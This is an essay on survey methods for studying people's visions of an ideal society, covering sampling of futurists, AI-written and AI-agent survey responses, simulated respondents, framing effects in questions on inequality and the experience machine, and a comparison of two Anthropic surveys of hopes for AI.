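Workshop organisers often invite specialists because they think specialists have thought about the future more than most people. Specialists may also want different things from the future than most people do. For *Portrait of a Futurist* (2025), Ipsos asked 126 people who study the future for a living questions from its survey of 50,237 adults in 50 markets.

| Statement | Public agree | Futurists agree |
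|---|---|---|
| I would like my country or the world to be the way it used to be | 57% | 11% |
| I fear that technical progress is destroying our lives | 57% | 27% |
| The world today is changing too fast | 83% | 56% |
| Economic growth matters more than people's happiness and wellbeing | 44% | 15% |
| We need modern technology because only this can solve future problems | 71% | 56% |
| Large differences in income and wealth are bad for society | 77% | 89% |
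| Traditions are an important part of society | 81% | 83% |

The first row matters most for research on utopias. More than half of the public would like to go back to how things were, but hardly any futurists would. A vision written by a workshop of futurists would probably leave out this wish, and the participants might not notice. The futurists also fear technology less than the public does, but they rely on it less for solutions.

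The experts are also more hopeful than the public about their own families (84% against 67%) but less hopeful about the world (24% against 31%). These are forecasts rather than wishes, but they could still affect how far a group of experts departs from the present when imagining a utopia.

Ipsos recruited the 126 futurists through a professional society and its contacts, so they may not represent the profession. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. The largest gaps between futurists and the public are too large for sampling error of that size to explain, but the gap in optimism about the world is not. The results also don't show that studying the future changes what people want. Futurists probably have more education and income than the average adult, and the gaps might be smaller if they were compared with members of the public from similar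 backgrounds. Whatever the cause of the gaps, the answers of futurists alone would be a poor guide to the public's.

### Answers written by language models

ChatGPT didn't exist when the British participants described life in fifty years. A participant today could paste the question into a chatbot and get an answer of the required length within seconds. The researcher could then have a sample with the right ages and countries, but with some answers that don't describe the participants' own visions.

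Estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to most of the time, partly because researchers count different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers from AI agents, which are programs that can operate a web browser and complete whole surveys by themselves. Two of these researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, but the distinction is still useful.

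For surveys with open questions, the more obvious worry is people who get help with their answers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded how 250 Americans typed and pasted their answers to a short survey about drones. They suspected AI use in under 10% of a group from Prolific and over 80% of a group from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each with about 50 people. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so a high rating did not rule out suspected AI use. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, so the error rate of these figures is unknown.

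Other figures are less alarming than they look. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. Some may have been translating the question or pasting in their own draft. Xu and Malkin also cite a survey in which 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer, but this figure counts people who have ever done so, not the answers that AI wrote.

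The evidence on AI agents has better error rates. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several commercial AI agents, and kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of these five, while all of the agents with simple instructions did. They then used the five tests on seven online platforms, where failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

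The formula for correcting coding errors also applies here. With a specificity of 97.6% and a sensitivity of 100%, the 6% who failed on Prolific becomes an estimate of about 4% agents, and the 41% on Mechanical Turk becomes about 40%. But the agent Atlas failed only two-thirds of the time when it had better instructions and a person helping it. If all agents were that hard to catch, the estimates would be about 6% and 60%. The estimates could also be too high, because people at home look things up and paste text more than people sitting near a research assistant, so some of those who failed were probably human.

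A preprint with 5,200 respondents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer agents. Its detector flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on nine other platforms. In an earlier trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't test. But Zhang and colleagues, who used their own tests, also found little sign of agents on Prolific and a serious problem on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

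The preprint concludes that careless or dishonest people do more damage than agents. Some of these people misstate where they live. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that many apparent bots are people in another country who speak little English and want the payment. Even their sincere answers would be wrong for a survey of American utopias, because they don't live in the United States.

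AI-written answers are particularly harmful in a study of visions because they resemble each other. Rilla and colleagues say that such answers vary less than people's own and tend to reflect Western norms. Suppose 30% of human respondents mention sustainability, but 90% of AI-written answers do. If AI writes a fifth of the answers, the researcher will report 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42%. If this happens in several countries, their visions will also seem to converge. Zulkey (2024) describes a "suspiciously nice" answer as one sign of AI writing, but this sign is of little help when the question asks for an ideal society.

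Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin asked this of a group on Prolific and suspected nobody in it of using AI, although Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of workers used it anyway. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the data fell. Researchers can record typing, with participants' permission, and report the results with and without suspicious answers.

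Researchers should be careful about deleting answers written with AI. Some people use it to translate or tidy up what they wanted to say, and might otherwise have left the question blank. Deleting their answers would again exclude people who find writing hard. Inviting respondents to record a spoken answer would keep more of these people in the sample, and spoken answers are also harder to automate.

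### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 52-year-old hospital cleaner with children, and have it answer as she might. This is cheap and seems to offer a way to include people whom surveys miss.

*UtopiaBench*, a website that ranks written visions of the future, has Claude Opus 4.5 compare the visions and vote on which are better, more specific and more plausible. Human visitors can vote too. At first the top-ranked vision was "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The site's creator didn't think it was a great vision of utopia. One result can't show that the model favours its maker, but a survey researcher would want to rule that out. When a reader objected to scoring by a language model, the creator replied that the AI votes were there to get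 the site started and might be just noise. The project has published no comparison between the model's votes and people's, so the model's error rate is unknown.

To measure the error, researchers would need answers from real people that the model had never seen. For each question, they could compare the shares of simulated and real people giving each answer, separately for groups such as rural women or people over 70, because a good overall match can hide large errors in small groups. They should also compare the spread of answers, since a model that gives all simulated cleaners the same typical answer could get the average right but miss every disagreement among cleaners.

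Adding more simulated people doesn't reduce these errors. A researcher could generate a million of them and claim a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but every answer would come from the same model and share its mistakes. The method would be most useful for groups that seldom take part in surveys and write little online, but it is also least trustworthy for them, because the model has little to learn from and researchers have few real answers to check it against. Simulations are better suited to testing a draft questionnaire, for example to find questions that every simulated person answers the same way.

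### People nobody can survey

Better sampling could include some of the people surveys now leave out. Most of the studies described so far questioned only adults, although teenagers could answer nearly all the same questions if their parents agreed. A four-year-old could say what she would like on her street, but she couldn't choose between two societies that differ in taxes and working hours, so adults have to answer such questions for her. When Australians told EveryGen that they wanted young people's wellbeing to improve, they were speaking on behalf of young people, who may have other ideas about what would make their lives better.

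People who will be born in 2150 can't answer a survey, and nobody knows how many of them there will be. Weighting can't correct for their absence, because it only multiplies answers that respondents have given. Researchers can ask people today to imagine living in 2150, but the answers are still guesses by people today. Karnofsky suspects that our world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, which suggests how bad such guesses might be. What future people want will also depend on the society they grow up in. If today's voters build a green utopia, their descendants may like it partly because they have never known anything else, and they might have been just as attached to a futurist one.

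Animals can't describe a society either, but they can show preferences. Animal welfare researchers let hens choose between kinds of flooring, or measure how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. These experiments give good evidence of what a hen wants among things she has experienced, but not of whether she would prefer a future in which nobody kept hens. Whether her interests ought to count is a moral question. If a person argues for that future on her behalf, the survey data still contain only a human's vision.

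## How wording, order and setting change the answers

Even with a perfect sample, a survey can't show what people want if a different questionnaire would have given a different result. Researchers can test for this with a *split sample*, in which random halves of the respondents answer different versions of a question. A difference between the halves that is too large to be chance must come from the question. With 500 people in each half, two percentages near 50% must differ by more than about six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

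A difference in answers is a framing effect only if both wordings ask about the same thing. "Do you want better hospitals?" and "Would you pay more tax for better hospitals?" are different questions, and someone can say yes to the first and no to the second without being confused. It is often hard to tell whether a new wording has changed the frame or the question.

### "Utopia", "ideal" and "better"

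In everyday English, "utopian" is usually an insult. Asked about their utopia, one person may write a fantasy and another may explain why utopias end badly, though both might have written about schools if the question had mentioned "a good society". A researcher could randomly split a sample into thirds and ask one about a "utopia", one about an "ideal society" and one about a "much better society". Coders who don't know which version each person saw could count the fantasies, warnings and practical improvements.

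People can also describe a "better" society just by saying which way things should change, whereas to describe an "ideal" one they have to say where things should end up. They may be sure of the direction without having thought about the end point. A dispute about wealth in the United States shows how much this difference matters.

### How equal should wealth be?

Norton and Ariely's *Building a Better America* (2011) reports a survey from December 2005, in which 5,522 members of an American online panel answered two sets of questions. In the first set, they saw pairs of unlabelled pie charts showing how much of a nation's wealth each fifth of its people owned, and chose which nation they would rather join if chance decided how rich they would be there. One chart showed perfect equality, another showed the United States, and a third showed a distribution between the two. The third was preferred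 to the American one by 92% of respondents and by 90% of those who had voted for George W. Bush.

Norton and Ariely gave this result the heading "Americans Prefer Sweden", but the third chart showed Sweden's distribution of income, not wealth. They used income because Sweden's wealth is also very concentrated at the top and would have given a weaker contrast. Respondents therefore preferred a distribution of wealth that neither the United States nor Sweden has.

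Respondents then typed in what share of American wealth they thought each fifth of the population owned, and what share it should own. On average, they thought the richest fifth owned 59%, when the true figure was about 84%, and they wanted it to own 32%. That ideal is much closer to the 20% the richest fifth would own in a perfectly equal country than to its actual share. Rich and poor respondents gave similar answers, as did Republicans and Democrats.

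Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that the response format had produced this ideal. Hardly anyone knows what a fifth of the population owns in total, so people may start from equal shares of 20% and adjust a little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Eriksson and Simpson asked people for percentages and also for the average household wealth, in dollars, in each fifth. The two formats are logically equivalent because each fifth contains the same number of households. If the richest fifth owns four times as much as the poorest fifth, its average household also owns four times as much as the average household in the poorest fifth.

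The answers were far from equivalent. These figures come from several of their surveys on Mechanical Turk and compare the wealth of the richest fifth with that of the poorest:

| | Answers in percentages | Answers in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| What people think the ratio is | about 20:1 | 1,500:1 |
| What they think it should be | 4:1 | 50:1 |
| Liberals' ideal | 3:1 | 50:1 |
| Conservatives' ideal | 5:1 | 200:1 |

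The actual wealth ratio was roughly 1,000:1, so people knew much more about inequality than their percentages suggested. Eriksson and Simpson also asked about visits to web pages, which are extremely unequal, and teachers' salaries, which aren't. When people answered in percentages, their estimates for wealth, web pages and salaries all fell between 5:1 and 21:1. When they estimated averages instead, the ratios were around 1,000:1 for wealth and web pages and 2.4:1 for salaries. The percentage format gave similar results for web pages and teachers' salaries, so it is a poor measure of what people believe about either.

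In *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used to study inequality*, Eriksson and Simpson (2013) tested whether people could convert average wealth into percentage shares. They gave 100 people the average household wealth of each fifth of an imaginary country: $1,000,000, $200,000, $50,000, $10,000 and $1,000. The richest fifth's share is its average divided by the sum of all five, or 1,000,000 / 1,261,000, which is about 79%. Nine people worked out the shares correctly. Six others tried and failed, typically answering 20% for every fifth.

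The dollar answers aren't necessarily people's true ideal. When Eriksson and Simpson explained the connection to 300 people and asked them to choose, 57% said 50:1 better reflected their view and 43% said 4:1. Those were the only two options, and many might have preferred something in between.

In *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, Norton and Ariely (2013) replied that one of their conclusions, that people want much less inequality than they think there is, holds in both formats. People would cut the ratio from 20:1 to 4:1 in one format and from 1,500:1 to 50:1 in the other. Eriksson and Simpson agree with this conclusion.

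The other findings, that Americans vastly underestimate inequality and that their ideal is nearly equal, both depend on asking for percentages. Liberals and conservatives also agree much less when the question is in dollars, with the conservatives' ideal ratio four times the liberals'. Eriksson and Simpson didn't repeat the choice between pie charts, which needs no arithmetic. But people who can't turn shares into household wealth may not have realised how different life would be in the nations the charts showed.

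So respondents were consistent about which way they wanted society to change, but not about the ideal end point. The same may well be true of other features of an ideal society, such as how much freedom or technology it should have.

### Question order and information

For decades, surveys in many countries have asked people what a company chairman and an unskilled worker earn, and then what each should earn. Dividing one ideal salary by the other gives an ideal pay ratio, which was 7:1 for the median American in one analysis. For *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality* (2018), researchers varied the questions at random among 577 Americans. They averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale, so that a few enormous numbers wouldn't dominate. Converted back into ratios, the averages are roughly:

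| What the researchers varied | Version | Ideal pay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Order and information | Ideal pay first, then actual pay | 15:1 |
| | Actual pay first, then ideal pay | 11:1 |
| | Researchers supply the true figures, then ask for ideal pay | 30:1 |
| Format | Answer in dollars | 9:1 |
| | Answer as a multiple of the worker's pay | 30:1 |

Question order made no clear difference, since chance could easily produce the gap between 15:1 and 11:1. People may think about present salaries before they name an ideal one, even if nobody asks them to. Order could still matter in other questionnaires. A survey that asks about hopes before concerns might put people in a hopeful mood, and researchers can check for this by swapping the order for half the sample.

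The true figures had a large effect, probably because they gave people a much higher starting point. One estimate puts the actual American ratio at 354:1, while respondents typically guess about 30:1. The figures also made people's ideal ratios a better measure of their attitudes. Everyone had answered 25 questions about inequality that needed no numbers, and the correlation between those answers and the ideal ratio was 0.34 among people who had seen the true figures, but only 0.12 or 0.13 in the other groups. When everyone starts from the same number, the distance they move from it reflects their attitudes. Supplying the facts can therefore help a researcher rank respondents, but the average ideal still depends on which number they saw first.

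The effect of answer format on how much inequality people accept varies between questions, so researchers have to test each format on the question they plan to ask. People accepted more wealth inequality when they answered in dollars than in percentages, but less pay inequality when they answered in dollars than in multiples, perhaps because $200,000 against $25,000 looks like a bigger gap than "eight times as much".

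Some researchers give people arguments as well as facts. One researcher surveyed 403 college-educated Americans while helping the philosopher Will MacAskill with a planned book on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a moral priority. Respondents first read a passage arguing that future people matter as much as present ones and that we can help them. After some questions, they read a second passage, which favoured a larger population and settlement beyond the solar system. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.79 for the claim that people in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today, and 6.03 for "We should do more to help future generations".

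A reader objected that these figures show only what people accept, perhaps temporarily, after reading two articles in favour of longtermism. The objection matters less for the survey's aim of finding out how people react to the arguments, since people had to read them first. But it does undermine the researcher's broader conclusion that people generally view some core ideas of longtermism favourably. Even the narrower aim called for a control group that read nothing, as the reader suggested, because without one nobody can tell whether the articles raised agreement, lowered it or had no effect.

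Other readers pointed out that the statements themselves invite agreement, because few people like to deny that others matter. Agreement fell to 4.25 when helping future generations meant paying five percentage points more in tax. That is a different question, not the same one framed differently, but it shows that the 6.03 is weak evidence of what people would give up.

The researcher replied that the ranking of the statements should hold even if agreement with all of them is exaggerated. That is right only if agreement is exaggerated about equally for each statement, and a statement that sounds kind probably gains more agreement this way than a prediction does. Researchers can check for exaggeration by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as "People alive today matter more than people in the distant future". If most people in each half agree with the statement they are given,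 neither result shows much about their values.

### Leaving the life one has

Many questions about utopia ask people to exchange their present society for an unfamiliar one. People may refuse because they dislike the new society or because they dislike leaving the old one. Philosophers have studied this problem with the *experience machine*, Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. The machine gives its users whatever experiences they want, and they believe everything is real while they are connected. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers took this as proof that people value contact with reality for its own sake.

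In 2010, Felipe De Brigard published a study that reversed the experience machine scenario. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the text quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), they learn that somebody connected them by mistake. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real life.

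De Brigard wrote three versions of the reversed experience machine scenario, in which students imagine they are already in the machine and choose whether to return to real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to return when told nothing about their real life, 50% when told they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when told they were in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports the 13% as the general result of the reversal. This makes the effect look far larger than it was, because the students in the prison version had an obvious reason to stay in the machine.

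Nearly all of the students should have left the machine if people cared only about reality, and nearly all should have stayed if they cared only about keeping the life they knew. De Brigard explains the results by *status quo bias*, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions risk aversion, which fits the first version well because an unknown life might turn out to be dreadful. With 24 students per version, each figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the study shows that the usual refusal isn't stable, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

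Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), changed the scenario in steps. When students read Nozick's own version, 84% refused the machine and 16% accepted. Removing distractions raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, rather than what the respondent would do, added 12 points. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half her life in the machine, so neither choice meant keeping things as they were. This added 12 more points and brought acceptance to 55%, allowing for rounding.

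Weijers asked about a stranger partly because people are less attached to a stranger's present life. But this may also change the question, since someone can insist on reality for herself without insisting on it for others. Researchers who study ideal societies must also choose whether to ask what people want for themselves or what they think is best for everyone. The hospital cleaner might most like to live in a quiet town near her children, and still think that big cities are better for people in general. Researchers can ask a random half of the sample about "the society you would most like to live in" and the other half about "the best society for everyone".

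Researchers can easily mistake a change in the question for a change in framing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill. The pill changes how people feel without hiding the real world from them, so they no longer have to give up reality to accept it. The pill also sounds more familiar, so part of the rise may be a framing effect.

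Reversal also works for ordinary social questions. A survey could ask half its sample to imagine a society with a five-day week and decide whether to move to four days with lower pay. It could ask the other half to imagine already having the four-day week and lower pay, and decide whether to return to five days with higher pay. If 40% of the first half and 60% of the second choose the four-day week, attachment to the starting point accounts for the 20-point gap.

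### Distant dates and concrete details

When a date is very far away, people may have no real opinion to report. The 403 Americans mostly agreed that humanity would still exist in a thousand years (an average of 5.36 out of 7), but average agreement was only 4.19 for a million years. Agreement that life would be better for the average person fell from 4.49 to 3.97. Answers about a million years clustered around 4, "neither agree nor disagree". These are forecasts, but wishes for such a distant time may be just as vague. To find out, researchers can ask random groups about different dates and offer "I have no view" as a separate answer, so that a lack of opinion isn't mistaken for a moderate one.

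Concrete details give people something to picture and therefore to dislike, which Karnofsky thinks is one reason whole utopias score badly. But details don't always matter. In 2025, an American interested in AI paid a polling company to ask the public unusual questions, including one about a cheap, painless and safe way to change one's appearance. Some respondents read only about height, body type and facial features, while others read that they could look like a celebrity. Support was about 23% for both versions, within one percentage point. With a few hundred people in each group, the poll could have missed a difference of five points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 20.

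The same pollster tried three descriptions of abundance:

- Everyone could work on whatever they liked and live well, while robots did the rest. This had 51% in favour and 25% against.
- Magic supplied everything, without taking it from anyone. Support fell to 38%, with 34% against.
- Everyone earned ten times as much, after inflation. Here 39% were in favour and 19% against.

The versions with robots, magic and money describe different futures, so these gaps aren't purely framing effects. The pollster also tried the versions one after another instead of splitting a single sample. Still, a newspaper could have reported from the first result that half of Americans want a world of plenty, or from the second that they are divided.

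### When people reject the hypothetical

The pollster also asked whether people would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, assuming they could change their minds later. Sixty-six percent said yes, 14% said no and 20% weren't sure. The share who said yes was more than twice as high as in Hornsey and colleagues' international research. Telling people they could change their minds may explain some of the gap, though the two studies also surveyed people in different countries.

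A "no" to a question about living forever can mean "I wouldn't want that" or "that can't happen". One reader of the poll described acquaintances who would say no because they believe nothing can last forever. A researcher who counted them as opposed to long life would mistake a belief about what is possible for a preference.

Telling people to assume that a problem doesn't exist may not change their answers much. The pollster's respondents had worried most about overpopulation and inequality, so in another version the pollster asked people to assume that both were solved. The results hardly changed. The pollster took this to mean that the stated worries weren't people's real objections, but the results would look the same if the worries were real and people didn't believe that the problems were solved.

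The longtermism survey provides direct evidence that people disregard such assurances. Respondents compared two civilisations, one with a billion people in each generation and one with ten billion. The question stated that people were equally happy in both, and that neither had problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. Even so, among the 74 people who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, the most common reasons were that it would have more resources (25 people) and be less crowded (22).

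About a third of the people who refused the experience machine in Weijers's study rejected something they had been told to assume, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some worried that the machine would break down, and others said they had responsibilities to other people. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. Among those who chose reality in Löhr's study, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way.

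It isn't always clear whether the respondent or the researcher has misunderstood. Weijers treated "the machine seems scary or unnatural" as a sign of too much imagination, but according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. Likewise, someone who reads about a society without crime may suspect that it has secret police. This adds to the description, but it may also be a sensible guess about what such a society would require.

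Deleting answers from people who doubted a survey's assumptions can introduce a new bias. In the longtermism survey, 125 people were indifferent between the two civilisations. Some of them may have doubted the assumptions, and might have preferred the larger population if they had accepted them. A researcher who deleted only the doubters who chose the smaller civilisation would make the larger one look more popular than it was. Researchers should therefore ask every respondent the same follow-up question about whether they accepted the assumptions, whatever they chose.

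Less extreme scenarios also help. One reader suggested comparing two billion people with three billion, since both are well below today's population and neither sounds crowded. For immortality, researchers could first ask whether people think it is possible, and then whether they would want it if it were. People who think it is impossible can then say so in the first answer rather than by rejecting immortality in the second.

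### A checklist for framing effects

Researchers can try most of these checks on a small group before the main survey:

1. Split the sample. Change one thing at a time, such as the noun, the date, the order or the units of the answer. If people read information first, include a group that reads nothing.
2. Reverse the scenario, so that some respondents start in the new society and can choose today's. For statements that people agree or disagree with, include the opposite statement as well.
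3. Hold *cognitive interviews*, in which a few people think aloud as they answer. The interviewer asks them to put the question into their own words and explain how they reached their answer. A dozen such interviews might have revealed that people couldn't work out what share of the wealth each fifth owned.
4. Ask the same people again a few weeks later. The total can stay the same while individuals change their minds. If half of a sample wants a green utopia both times, but 40% of respondents have switched sides, most of them probably had no settled view, since 50% would switch if everyone tossed a coin.

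If two reasonable versions of a survey give different results, researchers should publish both, along with any findings the versions share. For Americans' ideal distribution of wealth, they would report a ratio somewhere between 4:1 and 50:1, and a clear wish for less inequality than people think exists.

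## Two surveys of hopes for AI compared

In late 2025, Anthropic asked two large groups of people what they hoped AI would do. Claude users mostly told an AI interviewer that they wanted help with their own work and lives. A general sample of Americans chose from a list and picked curing diseases most often. The two surveys also differed in what they asked, how people could answer and how Anthropic counted the answers. Any of these differences could have produced the contrast, so it does not establish that people who use AI care less about society than other people do.

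### 80,508 interviews in a week

Anthropic first tested its interviewing tool on 1,250 people from platforms for paid online work, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers set a study's goals, and Claude drafts an interview plan, which they edit. Claude then interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, choosing follow-up questions based on the answers. Afterwards, Claude and the researchers look for themes in the transcripts and count them.

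Nearly 98% of participants in the trial rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. These ratings don't show that their answers were accurate. When they described AI's main role in their work, 65% said that it helped them with tasks and 35% that it did tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of real Claude conversations, the split was almost even, at 47% and 49%. The two studies covered different people, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic also thinks people may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is.

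In December, Anthropic invited people with personal Claude accounts to an interview about their vision for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. The interviews took 10 to 15 minutes each, or roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours in total. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever, which The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls plausible.

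One participant kept a copy of the conversation and published it as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude asked, in this order:

1. What was the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?
2. If you had a magic wand, which part of your life would you want AI to help with?
3. What would that free you up to do, and why does it matter to you?
4. When has AI felt like a step towards that vision?
5. Could AI develop in ways that would be contrary to your vision or to what you value?
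6. Is there anything else we should understand?

Anthropic then had Claude sort the answers. It assigned each person one main hope:

| Main hope | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
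| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Another 1% described no hope. "Professional excellence" covers people who wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could concentrate on more demanding work. "Societal transformation" covers hopes of solving problems such as disease, poverty and climate change.

The follow-up questions partly shaped the results in the table. Anthropic reports that many people began with productivity and turned to their families or free time only when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible. If Anthropic had coded only people's first answers, professional excellence would probably have had a bigger lead.

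Anthropic also concludes that most of the visions reflect a wish for AI to help people live better, not just work faster. Repeated probing tends to produce general answers like this one. A person who wants a business and a person who wants fewer working hours both want to live better, but they want different things from AI.

### 51,993 Americans and a list of hopes

The Claude interviews couldn't reach people who don't use AI, so Anthropic paired the interviews with a survey of the American public, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 or over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity within each state, and the results are weighted to match the population on the same characteristics. Anthropic (2026) published the findings in *Results from the first Anthropic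 Public Record*.

Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most popular was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, chosen by 48% of respondents, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular.

The stated margin of error of 0.6 percentage points accounts for chance in sampling but not for differences between panel members and other Americans. Meng's formula shows that a large sample doesn't remove those differences.

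| | Claude interviews | Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Claude users in 159 countries | Americans on a YouGov panel |
| Subject | Help with anything in your life | Hopes for AI |
| Form of answer | Own words, with follow-up questions | Choice from 17 hopes |
| Hopes counted per person | One | Three |
| Setting | A chat with Claude, inside Claude | An online survey by a polling company |
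| Most common hope | Professional excellence, 18.8% | Curing diseases, 48% |

### One hope or three

If people in the Public Record had picked three of the 17 hopes at random, each hope would have been picked by 17.6% of them on average. Curing diseases was picked 2.7 times as often as that. Professional excellence led the interviews with 18.8%, a share that would be barely above chance in the Public Record. But the interviews sorted people into nine categories, so chance would give each category about 11%. Professional excellence had 1.7 times that share, and societal transformation had slightly less than it.

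A top-three share doesn't show how many respondents put a hope first. Of the 48% who picked curing diseases, all or none might have ranked it first. If a third of them did, its first-choice share would be 16%, which is less than professional excellence got in the interviews. Anthropic describes respondents as ranking their three hopes, so it may already have the data to calculate the actual share.

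Counting three hopes can't easily explain the whole difference, though. Even the 16% for disease alone is well above the 9.4% for societal transformation, which covers every kind of societal hope. The same calculation for disability adds another 12%, bringing the total to 28%, about three times the share for societal transformation.

The ranking of the hopes also depends on how finely Anthropic divided them. Anthropic itself suggests a broader grouping in which life management, time freedom and financial independence, which total 34.3%, are all ways of making room for life. Professional excellence and entrepreneurship, which both concern better work, total 27.5%, so work no longer ranks first.

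Few people in either survey made therapy a main hope. Personal transformation, another mixed category, took second place in the interviews, but only 21% of the people in it, or about 3% of all interviewees, wanted support with mental health. Its high rank therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the Public Record, where therapy and reducing loneliness did badly.

### For you or for everyone

Anthropic's write-up gives the central question as what AI would "do for you". The wording in the transcript is "help you with anything in your life", which also appears in another participant's transcript, *Anthropic Research Study*. Both versions ask for a personal wish, and the follow-up about what this would free the person to do also concerns their own life.

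The hospital cleaner might answer this question by saying she wants AI to sort out her shifts, but she might pick curing cancer if she were given a list of hopes for AI. She could hold both hopes, and neither answer would show which matters more to her. Cantril's respondents also seldom named social hopes when he asked about their own lives.

Hopes for oneself are also hard to separate from hopes for society when coding responses. Anthropic illustrates societal transformation with a Polish software engineer whose daughter has a neural disorder and who hopes AI will contribute to a cure. Many people in this category had lost relatives or lived with chronic illness. Someone who wanted AI to improve their own physical health would count under personal transformation, but both this person and the engineer might pick curing diseases in the Public Record.

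A later survey suggests Claude users readily talk about society when the question prompts them to. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked a new group of users to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years. About a third hoped the gains would be widely shared. Over half wanted people to work with AI on things that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted AI to take over tedious work.

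These results can't measure the effect of the wording exactly. An answer could count under several themes, which makes a share of one third look larger than it would in a survey that counted one hope per person. The question was about the economy, so few people had a reason to mention disease. The respondents were also unusual even among Claude users, since Anthropic left out people who rarely used Claude and only 12% of the rest were women. Still, people who use AI for their own work evidently have wishes for society too.

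### Naming a hope and recognising one

A list reminds people of things they wouldn't have thought of. "Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's" is easy to understand, has vivid examples and requires no sacrifice from the respondent, so it would probably do well on any list. But an interviewee who wants AI to finish her half-written novel can say exactly that, while a Public Record respondent has to find a listed item that roughly fits.

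The worries people reported give a better idea of how much providing a list can affect answers, because neither survey limited people to one worry. Claude could assign several worries to each interview and assigned 2.3 on average. In the Public Record, people rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms.

| Worry | Raised by Claude users in interviews | Americans at least somewhat worried |
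|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |

The listed figures are about three to four times as high as the interview figures, even though the interview category for jobs also included worries about wages and inequality. Some of the difference arises because every answer above the bottom of the five-point scale counted as worried. The interview question was also narrower, asking about developments that would conflict with the person's own vision.

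Differences in who was surveyed can explain only part of this gap. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, probably the closest match to Claude users, 54% were worried about job loss, while 24.6% of North Americans in the interviews raised jobs or the economy. The remaining difference of about 29 points comes mostly from how the questions were asked, unless Claude users differ greatly from other daily users.

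### How far usage alone can move a result

Daily users still differ from people who don't use AI at all, 70% of whom worried about job loss. For a sample made up only of these two groups, the result is easy to calculate:

share worried = (share of daily users × 54%) + (share of non-users × 70%)

| Daily users in the sample | Non-users in the sample | Worried about job loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 55.6% |
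| 50% | 50% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 68.4% |

Cutting the share of daily users from 90% to 10% raises the result by 12.8 points without anyone changing their mind. The calculation leaves out occasional users, so it illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't estimate public opinion.

One weakness of the Public Record is that its weights cover education and age but not AI use. If YouGov's panel contained 10 percentage points too many daily users and 10 too few non-users, the result for job loss would be 1.6 points too low, more than twice the stated margin of error.

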